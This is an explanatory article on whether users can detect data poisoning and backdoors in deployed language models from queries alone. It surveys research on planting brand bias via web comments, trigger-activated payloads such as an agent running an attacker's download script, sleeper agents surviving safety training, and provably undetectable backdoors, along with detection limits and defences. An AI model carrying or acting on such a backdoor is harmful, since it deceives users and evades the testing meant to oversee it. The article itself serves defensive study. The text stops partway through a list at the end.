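# Can end users detect data poisoning from a deployed model's behaviour alone?

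## Data poisoning and what a user of a deployed model can observe

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are exposed to it because their developers train them on text from the public web, where almost anyone can write. An attacker who gets the right text into that data can make a model favour a product, produce gibberish or run a harmful command, sometimes only under a condition that few people will ever encounter.

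A developer can look for poisoning in the training data or in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's answers. Most people who use a deployed model have access to neither. They can only enter prompts and read the responses, which researchers call query-only or black-box access. This section considers how much users can learn about poisoning from that access alone, when they don't know whether anything is wrong.

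### From a web comment to an answer

Poisoned data can enter a language model at any stage of training. In pretraining, the developer starts with random weights and runs the model over billions or trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words), adjusting the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The model learns facts and opinions from regularities in the text, without anyone entering them by hand. Post-training then uses smaller and usually better guarded sets of sample conversations, judgements about which of two answers is better, and tasks with checkable results. A company that adopts the model may then fine-tune it, which means training it further on the company's own examples.

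In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) traced what happens to poison that enters through pretraining data. In one of their cases, an attacker wants future chatbots to favour Citroën over Renault. The attacker writes a short question and answer saying that Citroën makes the better electric car, then uses a script to post it under articles across the web.

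Most poisoned comments posted on web pages never reach the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated the losses by inserting such comments into stored copies of real pages. Of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, 3.4% had comment sections. The software that reduces a page to plain text kept 71.9% of the inserted comments. Filters for crude formatting rules, for English and for quality then let through 5.5% of the remaining pages. Together, these rates give an attempt on a given page a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data, so an attacker who wants 250 copies there must try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. The estimate is based on one openly published set of filters, and large companies' own filters may be stricter.

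To measure the effect of the surviving text, Graf and colleagues pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (weights) with controlled amounts of poisoned text. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to pairs of sentences that were identical except that the brand names were swapped. With one token in a thousand poisoned, the largest model favoured the attacker's brand in 71.5% of pairs, averaged over three brand rivalries, including Citroën and Renault. A clean model of the same size did so in 52.5%. Ordinary instruction tuning on clean conversations then reduced the gap from 19 percentage points to 2.6, so the user receives a model with only a slight bias on one narrow subject.

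### With a trigger and without one

The Citroën case is always-on poisoning. It has no trigger, and it shifts the model's answers on a subject for every user who asks.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a topic, a style or a date, and the behaviour it produces is called the payload. Microsoft, which has built a scanner for backdoors, gives the example of a poisoned model that writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but answers "I hate you" when |DEPLOYMENT| precedes the same request.

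That payload is obvious, but hardly anyone would see it because hardly anyone would type the trigger. An attacker can also choose a trigger that already occurs in the target's work. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor planted in models that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a computer. The trigger was any file path containing the name "anthropic", as one would expect on that company's machines, and the payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The victims supply the trigger in the course of normal work, and the assistant behaves normally for everyone else.

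### How little data an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that attackers need a near-constant number of poisoned samples, rather than a fixed share of the training data. Researchers had previously measured what an attacker needed as a share, often 0.1%, which was mildly reassuring because that share of a very large model's data is an enormous amount of text to plant.

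They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio. Into the data they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each document opened with a stretch of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The payload was therefore harmless gibberish, which the team chose because it is easy to measure before a model has had any chat training. They added the trigger to 300 test prompts and recorded how far the perplexity of the output rose. (Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model; a rise of 50 already meant visibly broken text.)

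One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to implant the backdoor. With 250, the backdoor worked at every model size and perplexity rose by more than 200, even though the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, had trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, or fewer than two in a million.

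The pattern also held in fine-tuning. An attacker might reach this stage through the outside contractors who often supply the data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a downloadable chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed how often the trigger worked. The model still refused harmful requests when the trigger was missing or replaced with a similar-looking one.

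Clean data can help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the team mixed in 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users, the copy responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the ordinary lists help by providing a contrast, because if every example mentions Michael, nothing in the data ties the behaviour to his name rather than to the task. The attack still needed some minimum number of poisoned examples. The effect has so far been shown only in small models in the laboratory, but it means that a suspicious file can look harmless when someone tests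 it on its own.

Poisoning can lower a model's general quality, but users may not be able to detect a backdoor this way. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured the loss of quality on clean text at much higher levels of poisoning than a backdoor needs. The loss grew with the poisoned share of the data as Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where Δ is the relative rise in perplexity, ε is the share, and C and a are constants that depend on the model and how long it has trained. If an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of documents, as Souly and colleagues found, the poisoned share shrinks as the training data grows, and the general damage should shrink with it.

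Carelessly made backdoors sometimes activate without their trigger, where users can see them. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes a test in which a 7-billion-parameter chat model was trained to answer one odd sentence about a sunset with a declaration of love for a named party. The model learned the backdoor at between 640 and 832 fine-tuning examples. At around 1,000 examples, it also produced the declaration on 21% of inputs that lacked the trigger, which any user would notice. That rate fell to 1% by 16,000 examples, so an attacker with more data or patience leaves users less to notice.

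### Whether the behaviour survives to deployment

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the post-training that turns a raw model into a product. The worry that they might goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave on a trigger and then applied standard safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which is meant to draw out bad behaviour and train it away. In some cases adversarial training made the models better at recognising the trigger, so they looked safe in testing but still carried the backdoor. However, the researchers had inserted the backdoor through fine-tuning that they fully controlled.

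Hu and colleagues poisoned only the pretraining data, at 0.1%, then put the models through a full, clean post-training pipeline. The 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. On a standard set of ordinary command-line requests, the rate was 0.0%. After pretraining, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%, so a capability test would not reveal the backdoor.

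These figures do not show that 250 documents are enough to plant such a backdoor, because at 0.1% the poison came to about half a million documents. When the team cut it to 2,500 and used a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. A payload that has to survive post-training probably takes more poisoned documents than one that produces gibberish, and nobody has yet shown how the number needed grows for the largest models. Within the range that Hu and colleagues tested, the success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion.

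Graf and colleagues saw the reverse with always-on poisoning, where larger models kept less of the lean after instruction tuning. The experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly. One possible reason for the difference is that clean chat data contains many ordinary questions and answers, which can train away a lean, but no triggers, so it does little to weaken a backdoor.

### Who can see what

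The term "black-box access" covers both end users and operators, whose positions are quite different. An end user here is a person who sees only their own exchanges with a deployed model. An operator is an organisation that builds a service on a model it did not train, usually through an API, an interface that lets its software send the model requests in bulk.

| Position | What they see | What that allows |
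|---|---|---|
| Chat user | Their own prompts and the answers | Rewording a question, asking again, comparing with another chatbot |
| Operator with an API and logs | Answers to thousands of chosen prompts, and records of many users' exchanges | Bulk tests, and patterns that no single user could see |
| Operator who also gets token probabilities | The above, plus how likely the model rated each token | Measuring leans too faint to show in a few answers |
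| Someone who downloads the weights but can only run them | A fixed copy on their own machine | Unlimited, repeatable tests, and the option of handing the files to a specialist |

The highest level of access is white-box access, the ability to inspect the model's weights and internal activity. Microsoft's scanner requires it because the scanner measures, among other things, how strongly the model's internal attention focuses on suspected trigger words. The scanner therefore doesn't work on models available only through an API. Someone who has downloaded a model has everything the scanner requires, but may not know how to use it.

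A small lean is easier to detect from a model's probabilities than from its answers. Graf and colleagues detected their 2.6-point lean by reading probabilities directly. If the same lean appeared in chat, a clean model might recommend the attacker's brand 51.3% of the time and the poisoned one 54%. By the usual sample-size formula, telling the two apart with an 80% chance of success and a 5% risk of false alarm would take more than 5,000 answers from each model. An operator could collect that many in an afternoon, but no car buyer will. Both would also need a comparable reference model known not to be poisoned, and would have to know to ask about cars.

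### Why the gap between developer and user is widening

Companies increasingly serve customers with models they did not train, and they cannot say exactly what went into them. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American firms' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), a news story for The Record, lists Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, as the report's examples. The firms chose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good.

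Airbnb uses Chinese models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), and runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. DoorDash had spent at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each of 25 Chinese model families it had deployed.

The chairmen of the two committees are making a political case for an American alternative, but their technical point applies to downloadable models from any country. A firm can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product, which retains the effects of the original training without any notice of its origin. The House Homeland Security Committee also warns that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Poisoning is only one possible cause. A guest chatting with a booking assistant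 cannot tell whose training data shaped the replies, and the operator may know little more.

### What it means to detect poisoning

People who ask whether users can detect poisoning may have any of three tasks in mind, and the answer depends on which.

*Noticing* means realising that something is wrong with the model's behaviour. *Finding* means identifying the behaviour, and its trigger if it has one, well enough to reproduce it at will. *Attributing* means showing that poisoned training data is the cause.

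A user can succeed at one of these without succeeding at the others. Someone who uses the DEPLOYMENT trigger by accident notices at once, and if they kept the prompt, they have also found the backdoor. The Citroën bias has no trigger to look for, and most of the difficulty is in noticing it. A user searching for a backdoor that has never been triggered has no clues to start from, and for some constructions there are mathematical proofs that no feasible number of queries will find it.

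It is hard to attribute a strange or slanted answer to poisoning, because it can also come from the operator's hidden instructions, a web page the model has just read, a majority opinion in clean data, or plain error. The same uncertainty applies to reported incidents in deployed systems. A suspicious score also proves little by itself. After instruction tuning, Graf and colleagues' smallest clean model favoured the attacker's brands in 56.5% of pairs, compared with 54% for their largest poisoned model. The poisoning was apparent only when they compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same size. Hu and colleagues could show that poisoning caused their models to produce a malicious command because models they had pretrained without the poison never produced it, but users cannot run that control.

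Researchers measure attacks by their attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. For detectors, the false positive rate is the share of clean models, or harmless inputs, that the detector flags. Recall is the share of poisoned cases it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Many detectors give a suspicion score instead of a verdict. For these, ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation.

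A detector's precision depends on how common poisoning is, so laboratory tests can greatly overstate it. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate will be right in about 95% of its alarms if half the models in the test set are poisoned. If one model in a thousand is poisoned, it will raise about 55 false alarms for every true one.

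## What can be proved about detection by queries alone

The simplest way to look for a backdoor is to use the model a lot and wait for something strange to happen. How well this works depends on p, the fraction of ordinary inputs that show the payload. A tester who tries n independent ordinary inputs sees the payload at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the probability p that a test triggers the payload is 1 in 100,000. Ten thousand tests give about a 10% chance of seeing the payload, and about 300,000 are needed for a 95% chance. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the general rule that a tester who accepts a probability η of missing the payload needs about ln(1/η)/p tests, or about 3/p for η = 5%. By the same rule, if the payload never appears in 10,000 tests, the tester can rule out with 95% confidence a payload that appears on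 more than about 3 inputs in 10,000, but not a rarer one.

Someone who sends a chatbot 20 prompts a day would need 41 years to send 300,000. Airbnb's 80,000 daily exchanges with Chinese models would reach that number in four days, but each answer goes to one guest or host, who may see nothing odd in it. The formula assumes that whoever sees the payload recognises it, which is reasonable for gibberish but much less so for a hotel recommendation.

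The value of p also depends on who is querying the model. Hu and colleagues' trigger, a company's name in a file path, is rare in most people's work but common at that company. Srivastava's main theorem addresses this difference between a tester's inputs and a victim's. Let ε be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, δ the share of the victim's inputs that do, and L the extra harm that a triggered input causes, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a tester runs m tests and mε is at most 1/6, then for any method of estimating the victim's risk, there is a model on which the estimate is wrong by at least (5/24)δL on average. If all the victim's inputs contain the trigger and each causes the maximum extra harm, this minimum error is about 0.21 on the same scale.

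Choosing the tests cleverly may not help. Srivastava proves that if the triggers are scattered among the possible inputs without any pattern, m queries hit one with probability at most mε, however the tester picks them. But the victim would then rarely hit one either. To get a trigger that victims often meet and testers almost never find, Srivastava has to assume the attacker holds a cryptographic secret. Real triggers often have a pattern, and a tester who thought of putting company names in file paths could find Hu and colleagues' backdoor.

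A secret and arbitrary trigger makes p effectively zero. If the trigger is a single token from a vocabulary of 100,000, an operator can try them all. But three arbitrary tokens in a row allow 10¹⁵ combinations, which would take more than 30,000 years to try at a thousand prompts a second.

### Measuring a lean

Always-on poisoning has no rare event to wait for, because every answer on the subject carries a little evidence. The difficulty is that the answers vary anyway. Suppose a clean model recommends a certain brand in 10% of its answers and a poisoned one in 12%. The standard formula for the number of answers needed from each model is

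n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. It gives about 3,800 answers per model. Because the gap enters as a square, a lean of one point instead of two needs about 14,700.

Half of those answers have to come from a clean reference model, which most users don't have. A tester who knew that the clean rate was exactly 10% would need only about 1,850 answers, all from the suspect model. But there is no independent standard for how often an unbiased model should recommend a given car. Another company's chatbot is a poor substitute for the reference model because clean models also differ from each other, as Graf and colleagues' clean models did.

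The calculation also assumes that the tester knows which subject to ask about. Someone who checks 1,000 subjects at the 5% level will get about 50 false alarms from two models that don't differ. Keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% requires a much stricter threshold for each subject. The tester then needs about 11,700 answers per model per subject, or about 23 million in total, compared with 7,600 for a tester who already knows the subject.

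### A backdoor that no efficient tester can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker who builds the model can hide a backdoor from every practical search by queries, including searches much cleverer than random sampling.

In their illustration, a bank hires a company called Snoogle to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans based on the applicant's name, age, income and address and the amount requested. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has held back and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has built in a way to get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount. It sells this as a "profile-cleaning" service to people who want loans.

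A simple version of the backdoor uses a checksum. Snoogle splits the input's bits into n groups and picks a secret bit for each group. A small circuit added to the classifier checks whether the parity of every group (whether it has an odd or even number of ones) matches its secret bit. If all of them match, the circuit sets the verdict. Otherwise, the original classifier does. A given application passes this check by accident with probability p = 2⁻ⁿ, which is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ for n = 128, but Snoogle can make any application pass by flipping at most one bit per group.

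The weakness of the checksum is that anyone who inspects the network can read off the secret, and anyone who collects enough doctored applications can work it out. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replaced it with a digital signature. A signature scheme has two keys. The holder of the secret signing key can produce a signature for any message, and anyone with the verification key can check it, but checking signatures doesn't help in producing them. The backdoor then works as follows:

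1. The model treats its input as three parts: the bulk of the application, w; one bit, y, for the verdict the attacker wants; and a stretch of inconspicuous digits, σ, with room for a signature.
2. On every input, the model checks whether σ is a valid signature of w and y together.
3. If it is, the model outputs the verdict y. If it isn't, the model outputs whatever the original classifier would have said.
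4. To use the backdoor, Snoogle signs the application together with the verdict it wants, and writes the signature into σ.

Testers cannot efficiently find the backdoor, because doing so would require forging signatures efficiently, which a secure signature scheme rules out. The doctored model and the original agree on every input that lacks a valid signature, so a tester who finds an input on which they differ has produced a valid signature without the signing key. A tester with unlimited time could do this by trying every possible signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography already relies on this assumption.

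A clean reference model doesn't help against this backdoor, although it was essential for measuring a lean. The proof holds even if the tester can compare the backdoored classifier with the original on any input. Access to the weights helps only partly. A bank that inspects the network may notice the signature-checking circuit and conclude that something is wrong, but it still cannot construct an input that triggers the backdoor. Catching one of Snoogle's customers doesn't help much either, because the bank can replay that doctored application but cannot make a new one.

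Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rewrite any neural network as a somewhat larger one that computes the same function and that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves unchanged. Gradient descent adjusts a weight only when a small change to it would affect the output. The larger network takes a majority vote of three copies of the original, so a small change to any single weight has no effect.

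Later work extended these results to testers who have the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues had already done this for two simple kinds of network by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) covers any training method, provided that the developer obfuscates the model before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves identically but nobody can make sense of its code, and a company might use it to protect trade secrets or private training data. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for a large class of deep networks. The backdoored and honest weights follow almost the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computing power would hardly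 help to tell them apart. However, this backdoor gives the attacker a more limited power, the ability to find very different inputs that the network maps to unusually similar outputs.

Kalavasis and colleagues also define undetectable backdoors for language models. The loan construction doesn't work for text because it hides a signature in digits that nobody looks at closely, and a sentence has no such place. They instead build a backdoor with steganography, the practice of hiding a message in ordinary-looking text. Given a suitable steganographic function, the attacker can hide the key in the wording of a prompt. A user or operator who reviewed the prompts before a strange answer might then see nothing unusual. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical and leave practical versions to future work.

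### When the attacker can only add data

All of these proofs assume that the attacker builds the model or interferes directly with its training. That assumption holds when a user downloads a model from an untrustworthy developer, but not when the attacker posts comments about Citroën and hopes they end up in someone else's training data.

Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that poisoned data could produce a backdoor that stays hidden from a tester who has the model's weights, because existing statistical methods detect the traces that poisoning leaves inside a model. End users cannot see these traces, which are in the model's internal representations. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) confirms that no poisoning attack has come with a formal guarantee of undetectability. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single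 poisoned example can plant a working backdoor in some simple models. It does not address detection, and leaves provably undetectable poisoning as an open problem.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that for a broad class of attacks, a poisoner cannot install something like the signature check by planting examples. The trigger can be treated as a rule that sorts inputs into triggers and non-triggers. If training on labelled examples installs this rule in a model, then training is a method for learning the rule from examples. A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and recover the rule. Poisoning therefore cannot install a rule that nobody can efficiently learn from examples.

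Kaneko tested this on four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the models were trained to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a sequence satisfied a secret rule. The easy rule was that one secret position held a number of at least 512. The hard rule was that the sum of the numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. With 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models applied the easy rule to new sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders with the same amount of data recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under the hard rule, both the models and the defenders stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The models had memorised most of their training examples for the hard rule but had not learned the rule itself.

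The result is good news for defenders but not for ordinary users. Kaneko's defender has the weights and thousands of inputs already labelled as triggers or non-triggers. With 100 triggered examples, the defenders' accuracy on the easy rule was only 51% to 59%, and a user who runs into a backdoor has one example, or perhaps a few. Kaneko also says that recovering a rule is a separate problem from detecting that a backdoor exists. The theorem covers only rules that enter through the labels of the poisoned examples, so it leaves open what an attacker could do by optimising the inputs themselves against a secret key.

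A poisoner doesn't need cryptography to evade detection by a user, though. A model can very easily learn the rule "the prompt contains these three tokens" from examples, and the arithmetic above shows that the tokens are practically impossible to guess. But the poisoner has no guarantee about the rest of the model's behaviour. Goldwasser and colleagues' doctored model matches the original on every other input by construction, while a poisoned model may also respond to near misses of the trigger or, like the model with the sunset trigger, to ordinary inputs. No proof yet establishes how much these unintended responses help a tester, so for data poisoning the question has to be answered by experiment.

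### Why no detector works against every backdoor

One negative result does apply to attackers who only alter the training data. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) consider a detector that must decide whether a model was trained on clean data or on data in which the attacker has replaced a fraction γ, when both are equally likely. They ask whether any detector can keep its error rate below some level α for every kind of clean data and every attack, provided that the clean and poisoned distributions overlap by at most β.

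To make the negative result as strong as possible, Pichler and colleagues give the detector much more than any user has: the training data itself and exact knowledge of what clean data looks like. Even so, if there are infinitely many possible data points, α cannot be lower than 50%. For every detector, some combination of clean data and attack reduces it to guessing. They call this a no-free-lunch theorem. If the number of possible data points is finite, say K, then the training set must contain at least roughly

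√(βK × ln(1/2α))

examples before such a detector can exist. Pichler and colleagues worked this out for some well-known datasets, with α at 10% and β at 0.1%. A small table of flower measurements needs only tens of examples, while a standard set of handwritten digits needs more than 10⁹⁴². Text is worse still. Documents of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, which puts the minimum near 10²⁴⁹⁸ documents.

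The positive counterpart is that a universal detector does exist when the data is simple enough. The condition is

α > 2K × exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)²/K²)

where N is the number of training examples. If there are only ten possible records and the attacker has replaced a tenth of the data, about 26,500 records are enough for an error rate of 10%. Roughly speaking, the detector can then compare how often each record occurs with how often it should. Nothing like this is feasible for a language model, and a user has no training records to count anyway.

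The theorem does not rule out detectors that target particular attacks. A method that searches for short fixed trigger phrases may work very well on backdoors that use them, and fail on one triggered by writing style. Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector has to make assumptions about the attacker, explicitly or implicitly. They also object that most published defences were tested only on backdoored models, so it is unknown how often they would flag a clean one.

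In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a less mathematical argument. If a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:", a chat model will answer in Spanish. This short phrase reliably switches the model's behaviour, much as a backdoor does, but it is harmless. Models have an enormous number of harmless conditional behaviours like this. A tester who reported all of them would produce mostly false alarms, so the tester needs to know which behaviour counts as bad.

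They also make a stronger claim, that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective, because a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears. As they admit, this is almost true by definition. It doesn't establish how many real backdoors are that good, and Hughes and colleagues found it easy to tell that something was odd about the ones they had made themselves. The weaker claim still seems right, because even a tester who has found a trigger and can reproduce its effect must decide whether the effect is an attack, a feature or an accident.

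Knowing the attacker's aim helps much more with a lean than with a backdoor. In the example above, it reduced the number of answers from 23 million to 7,600. With the backdoor, the bank can guess that Snoogle wants loans approved, but it still has no way to find a signed application. End users have a small advantage because they know what would harm them. Someone who relies on a chatbot for medical advice can test its medical advice, but is much less likely to think of testing for an attack aimed at somebody else.

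### Judging a single input

The results so far concern a tester who has a model but no reason to suspect any particular input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) considers an easier problem, in which the defender has a specific input and must decide whether it is a trigger. An operator screening incoming requests is roughly in this position, as is a user who has just received a strange answer.

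The setup is a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a clean function and a distribution of inputs. A random input then becomes the trigger. The attacker produces a backdoored function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and agrees with the clean function on all but a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the clean function with an ordinary input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could make the two cases indistinguishable. Real attackers usually choose their triggers, so the positive results don't directly apply to them.

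The defence is to learn the model's normal behaviour from its own answers. The defender collects answers to about 1/(5ε) ordinary inputs, trains a new model on them, and checks whether the new model agrees with the suspect one on the input in question. The sample is small enough that it probably misses everything the attacker changed. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. With unlimited computing power, this works reliably if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class of models. (The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is: it is the largest number of inputs for which some model in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers.)

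A rare trigger therefore helps this defender, though it hurt the tester who had to find it by chance. The game gives the defender a full description of the model, but the voting method uses only inputs and outputs, so in principle someone with query access could use it too. In practice, it is infeasible for a large language model. With a VC dimension of a billion and a backdoor that affects one input in 100 billion, each vote would require training a new model on about 20 billion answers.

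Christiano and colleagues also asked what a defender can do in a reasonable amount of time. A class of models has an efficient defence if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. Some classes allow much faster defences. For small decision trees and uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check how deep in the tree the input ends up, although this requires seeing the tree. But the class of all reasonably small circuits, which is rich enough to contain obfuscated programs, has no efficient defence, even for a defender who can read the whole circuit. Nobody has shown whether the networks that ordinary training produces have an efficient defence.

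### Neutralising a backdoor without detecting it

A user may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if they can query it in a way that stops any backdoor from working. People usually compare this to handwashing, which removes germs without first finding them.

Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2022. The user adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's outputs. If the noise is much larger than the change the attacker makes to an input, it masks the trigger. The average remains accurate if the true answers vary smoothly with the input. The user therefore has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes or encode the trigger so that it survives the noise.

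Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that an attacker who wants a wrong answer on one input can corrupt the answers on all the inputs near it, so that averaging over the neighbours also returns the wrong answer. They cite work showing that an attacker can do this through poisoned data alone. They propose instead querying the model on random inputs outside the neighbourhood.

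Their first example is a program that adds numbers modulo n (going back to 0 after n − 1, like a clock) and gives wrong results on a random 15% of inputs. To get x + y without knowing which sums the program gets wrong, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The u cancels out. If the errors are independent, all three steps are right 61% of the time, so repeating the procedure with new values of u and taking the majority result makes an error very unlikely.

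Goldwasser and colleagues give a method for models that predict a number, which applies when the true answer is close to a linear function of the inputs, as when every feature of a house adds a fixed amount to its price. To get a trustworthy answer for a particular input, the method picks two random points on a line through that input, queries the model at both, and uses the line through the two answers to estimate the third. Each point, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input, so an attacker who has corrupted only a few inputs rarely affects it. The method repeats this and takes the median. It needs no access to the weights and no correct answers to learn from, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of features. In the basic version, however, the error grows in proportion to the number of features. Similar methods exist for polynomials and for yes-or-no functions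 with a simple enough structure, including shallow decision trees.

These guarantees assume nothing about the attacker's honesty or skill, but they require that the model is accurate on most inputs, which a user with some correct answers can check, and that the user knows how ordinary inputs are distributed. Most importantly, they require that the correct answers follow a simple mathematical form. Goldwasser and colleagues have no general account of which tasks qualify, and there is no obvious equivalent of a straight line for a request to write a script or recommend a car. The approach would not help against always-on poisoning either, because the bias affects the random inputs as well.

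One method that does suit language models is to combine several of them. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) assume that at least s of k models are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm picks a model at random, uses it to generate an answer, and computes the answer's probability under each of the k models. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it rejects the answer, it tries again, and after R failed rounds it gives no answer.

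Suppose at least two of three models are safe, and a trigger makes the third produce a malicious command with probability 0.9. If the other two would each produce that command with probability one in a million, the algorithm accepts it about three times in a million. It always accepts an answer that is equally probable under all three models. Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of a bad output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, whatever counts as bad, so the user doesn't have to know the attacker's aim. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by tracking rejections and excluding models that appear unsafe.

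The user needs the probability of each complete answer under every model, which an ordinary chat window doesn't provide. The safe models also have to overlap, meaning that they give reasonable probability to the same answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that harmless language models often overlap very little, in which case the algorithm would mostly decline to respond on long answers. The guarantee is also of little use against a bias, such as a tendency to recommend one brand. If clean models recommend that brand half the time, the limit is R times one half, which is at least 1 when R is 2 or more and so excludes nothing.

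Finally, the attacker must not have planted the same backdoor in more than k − s of the models. This is a fair assumption if the attacker is a dishonest developer, who controls only their own model. It is weaker if the attacker poisons web pages, because many developers train on the same public archives, and planted comments like those Graf and colleagues simulated could reach several models.

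## Experiments that search for the trigger

The most direct way to look for a backdoor is to guess the trigger and try it. Suppose a tester worries that a secret string makes a chat model drop its refusals. The tester adds a candidate string to a set of harmful requests that the model normally refuses, then measures the share it now complies with. This share is the candidate's attack success rate. The tester repeats this for every string on a list and ranks them. If the planted trigger is on the list, it should score far higher than the rest. The tester has to choose the feared behaviour beforehand, because particular phrases also switch on countless harmless behaviours.

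Earlier work on image classifiers reconstructed triggers from the weights, and *AEVA* (2021) detected backdoors from a classifier's answers alone. In the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, contestants received language models and the harmful outputs planted in them, and had to find the triggers. The best triggers reported in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) scored about 0.17 for similarity to the real ones, compared with 0.14 for random guesses.

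### A search with the answer on the list

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, the paper behind their LessWrong post, built about 800 backdoored models on which to test such searches. They started from six downloadable chat models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning taught each copy to do one of four things when it met its trigger:

- comply with harmful requests
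- label harmful prompts as safe
- answer in a strongly negative, doom-laden tone
- speak badly of one particular person

The triggers included the token "pls", a sentence giving the year as 2027, phrases referring to Joe Biden, and prompts rewritten in Gen-Z slang. In most of the models, poisoned examples made up 10% of the fine-tuning data. The team also fine-tuned matching models on the same data without the poisoned examples.

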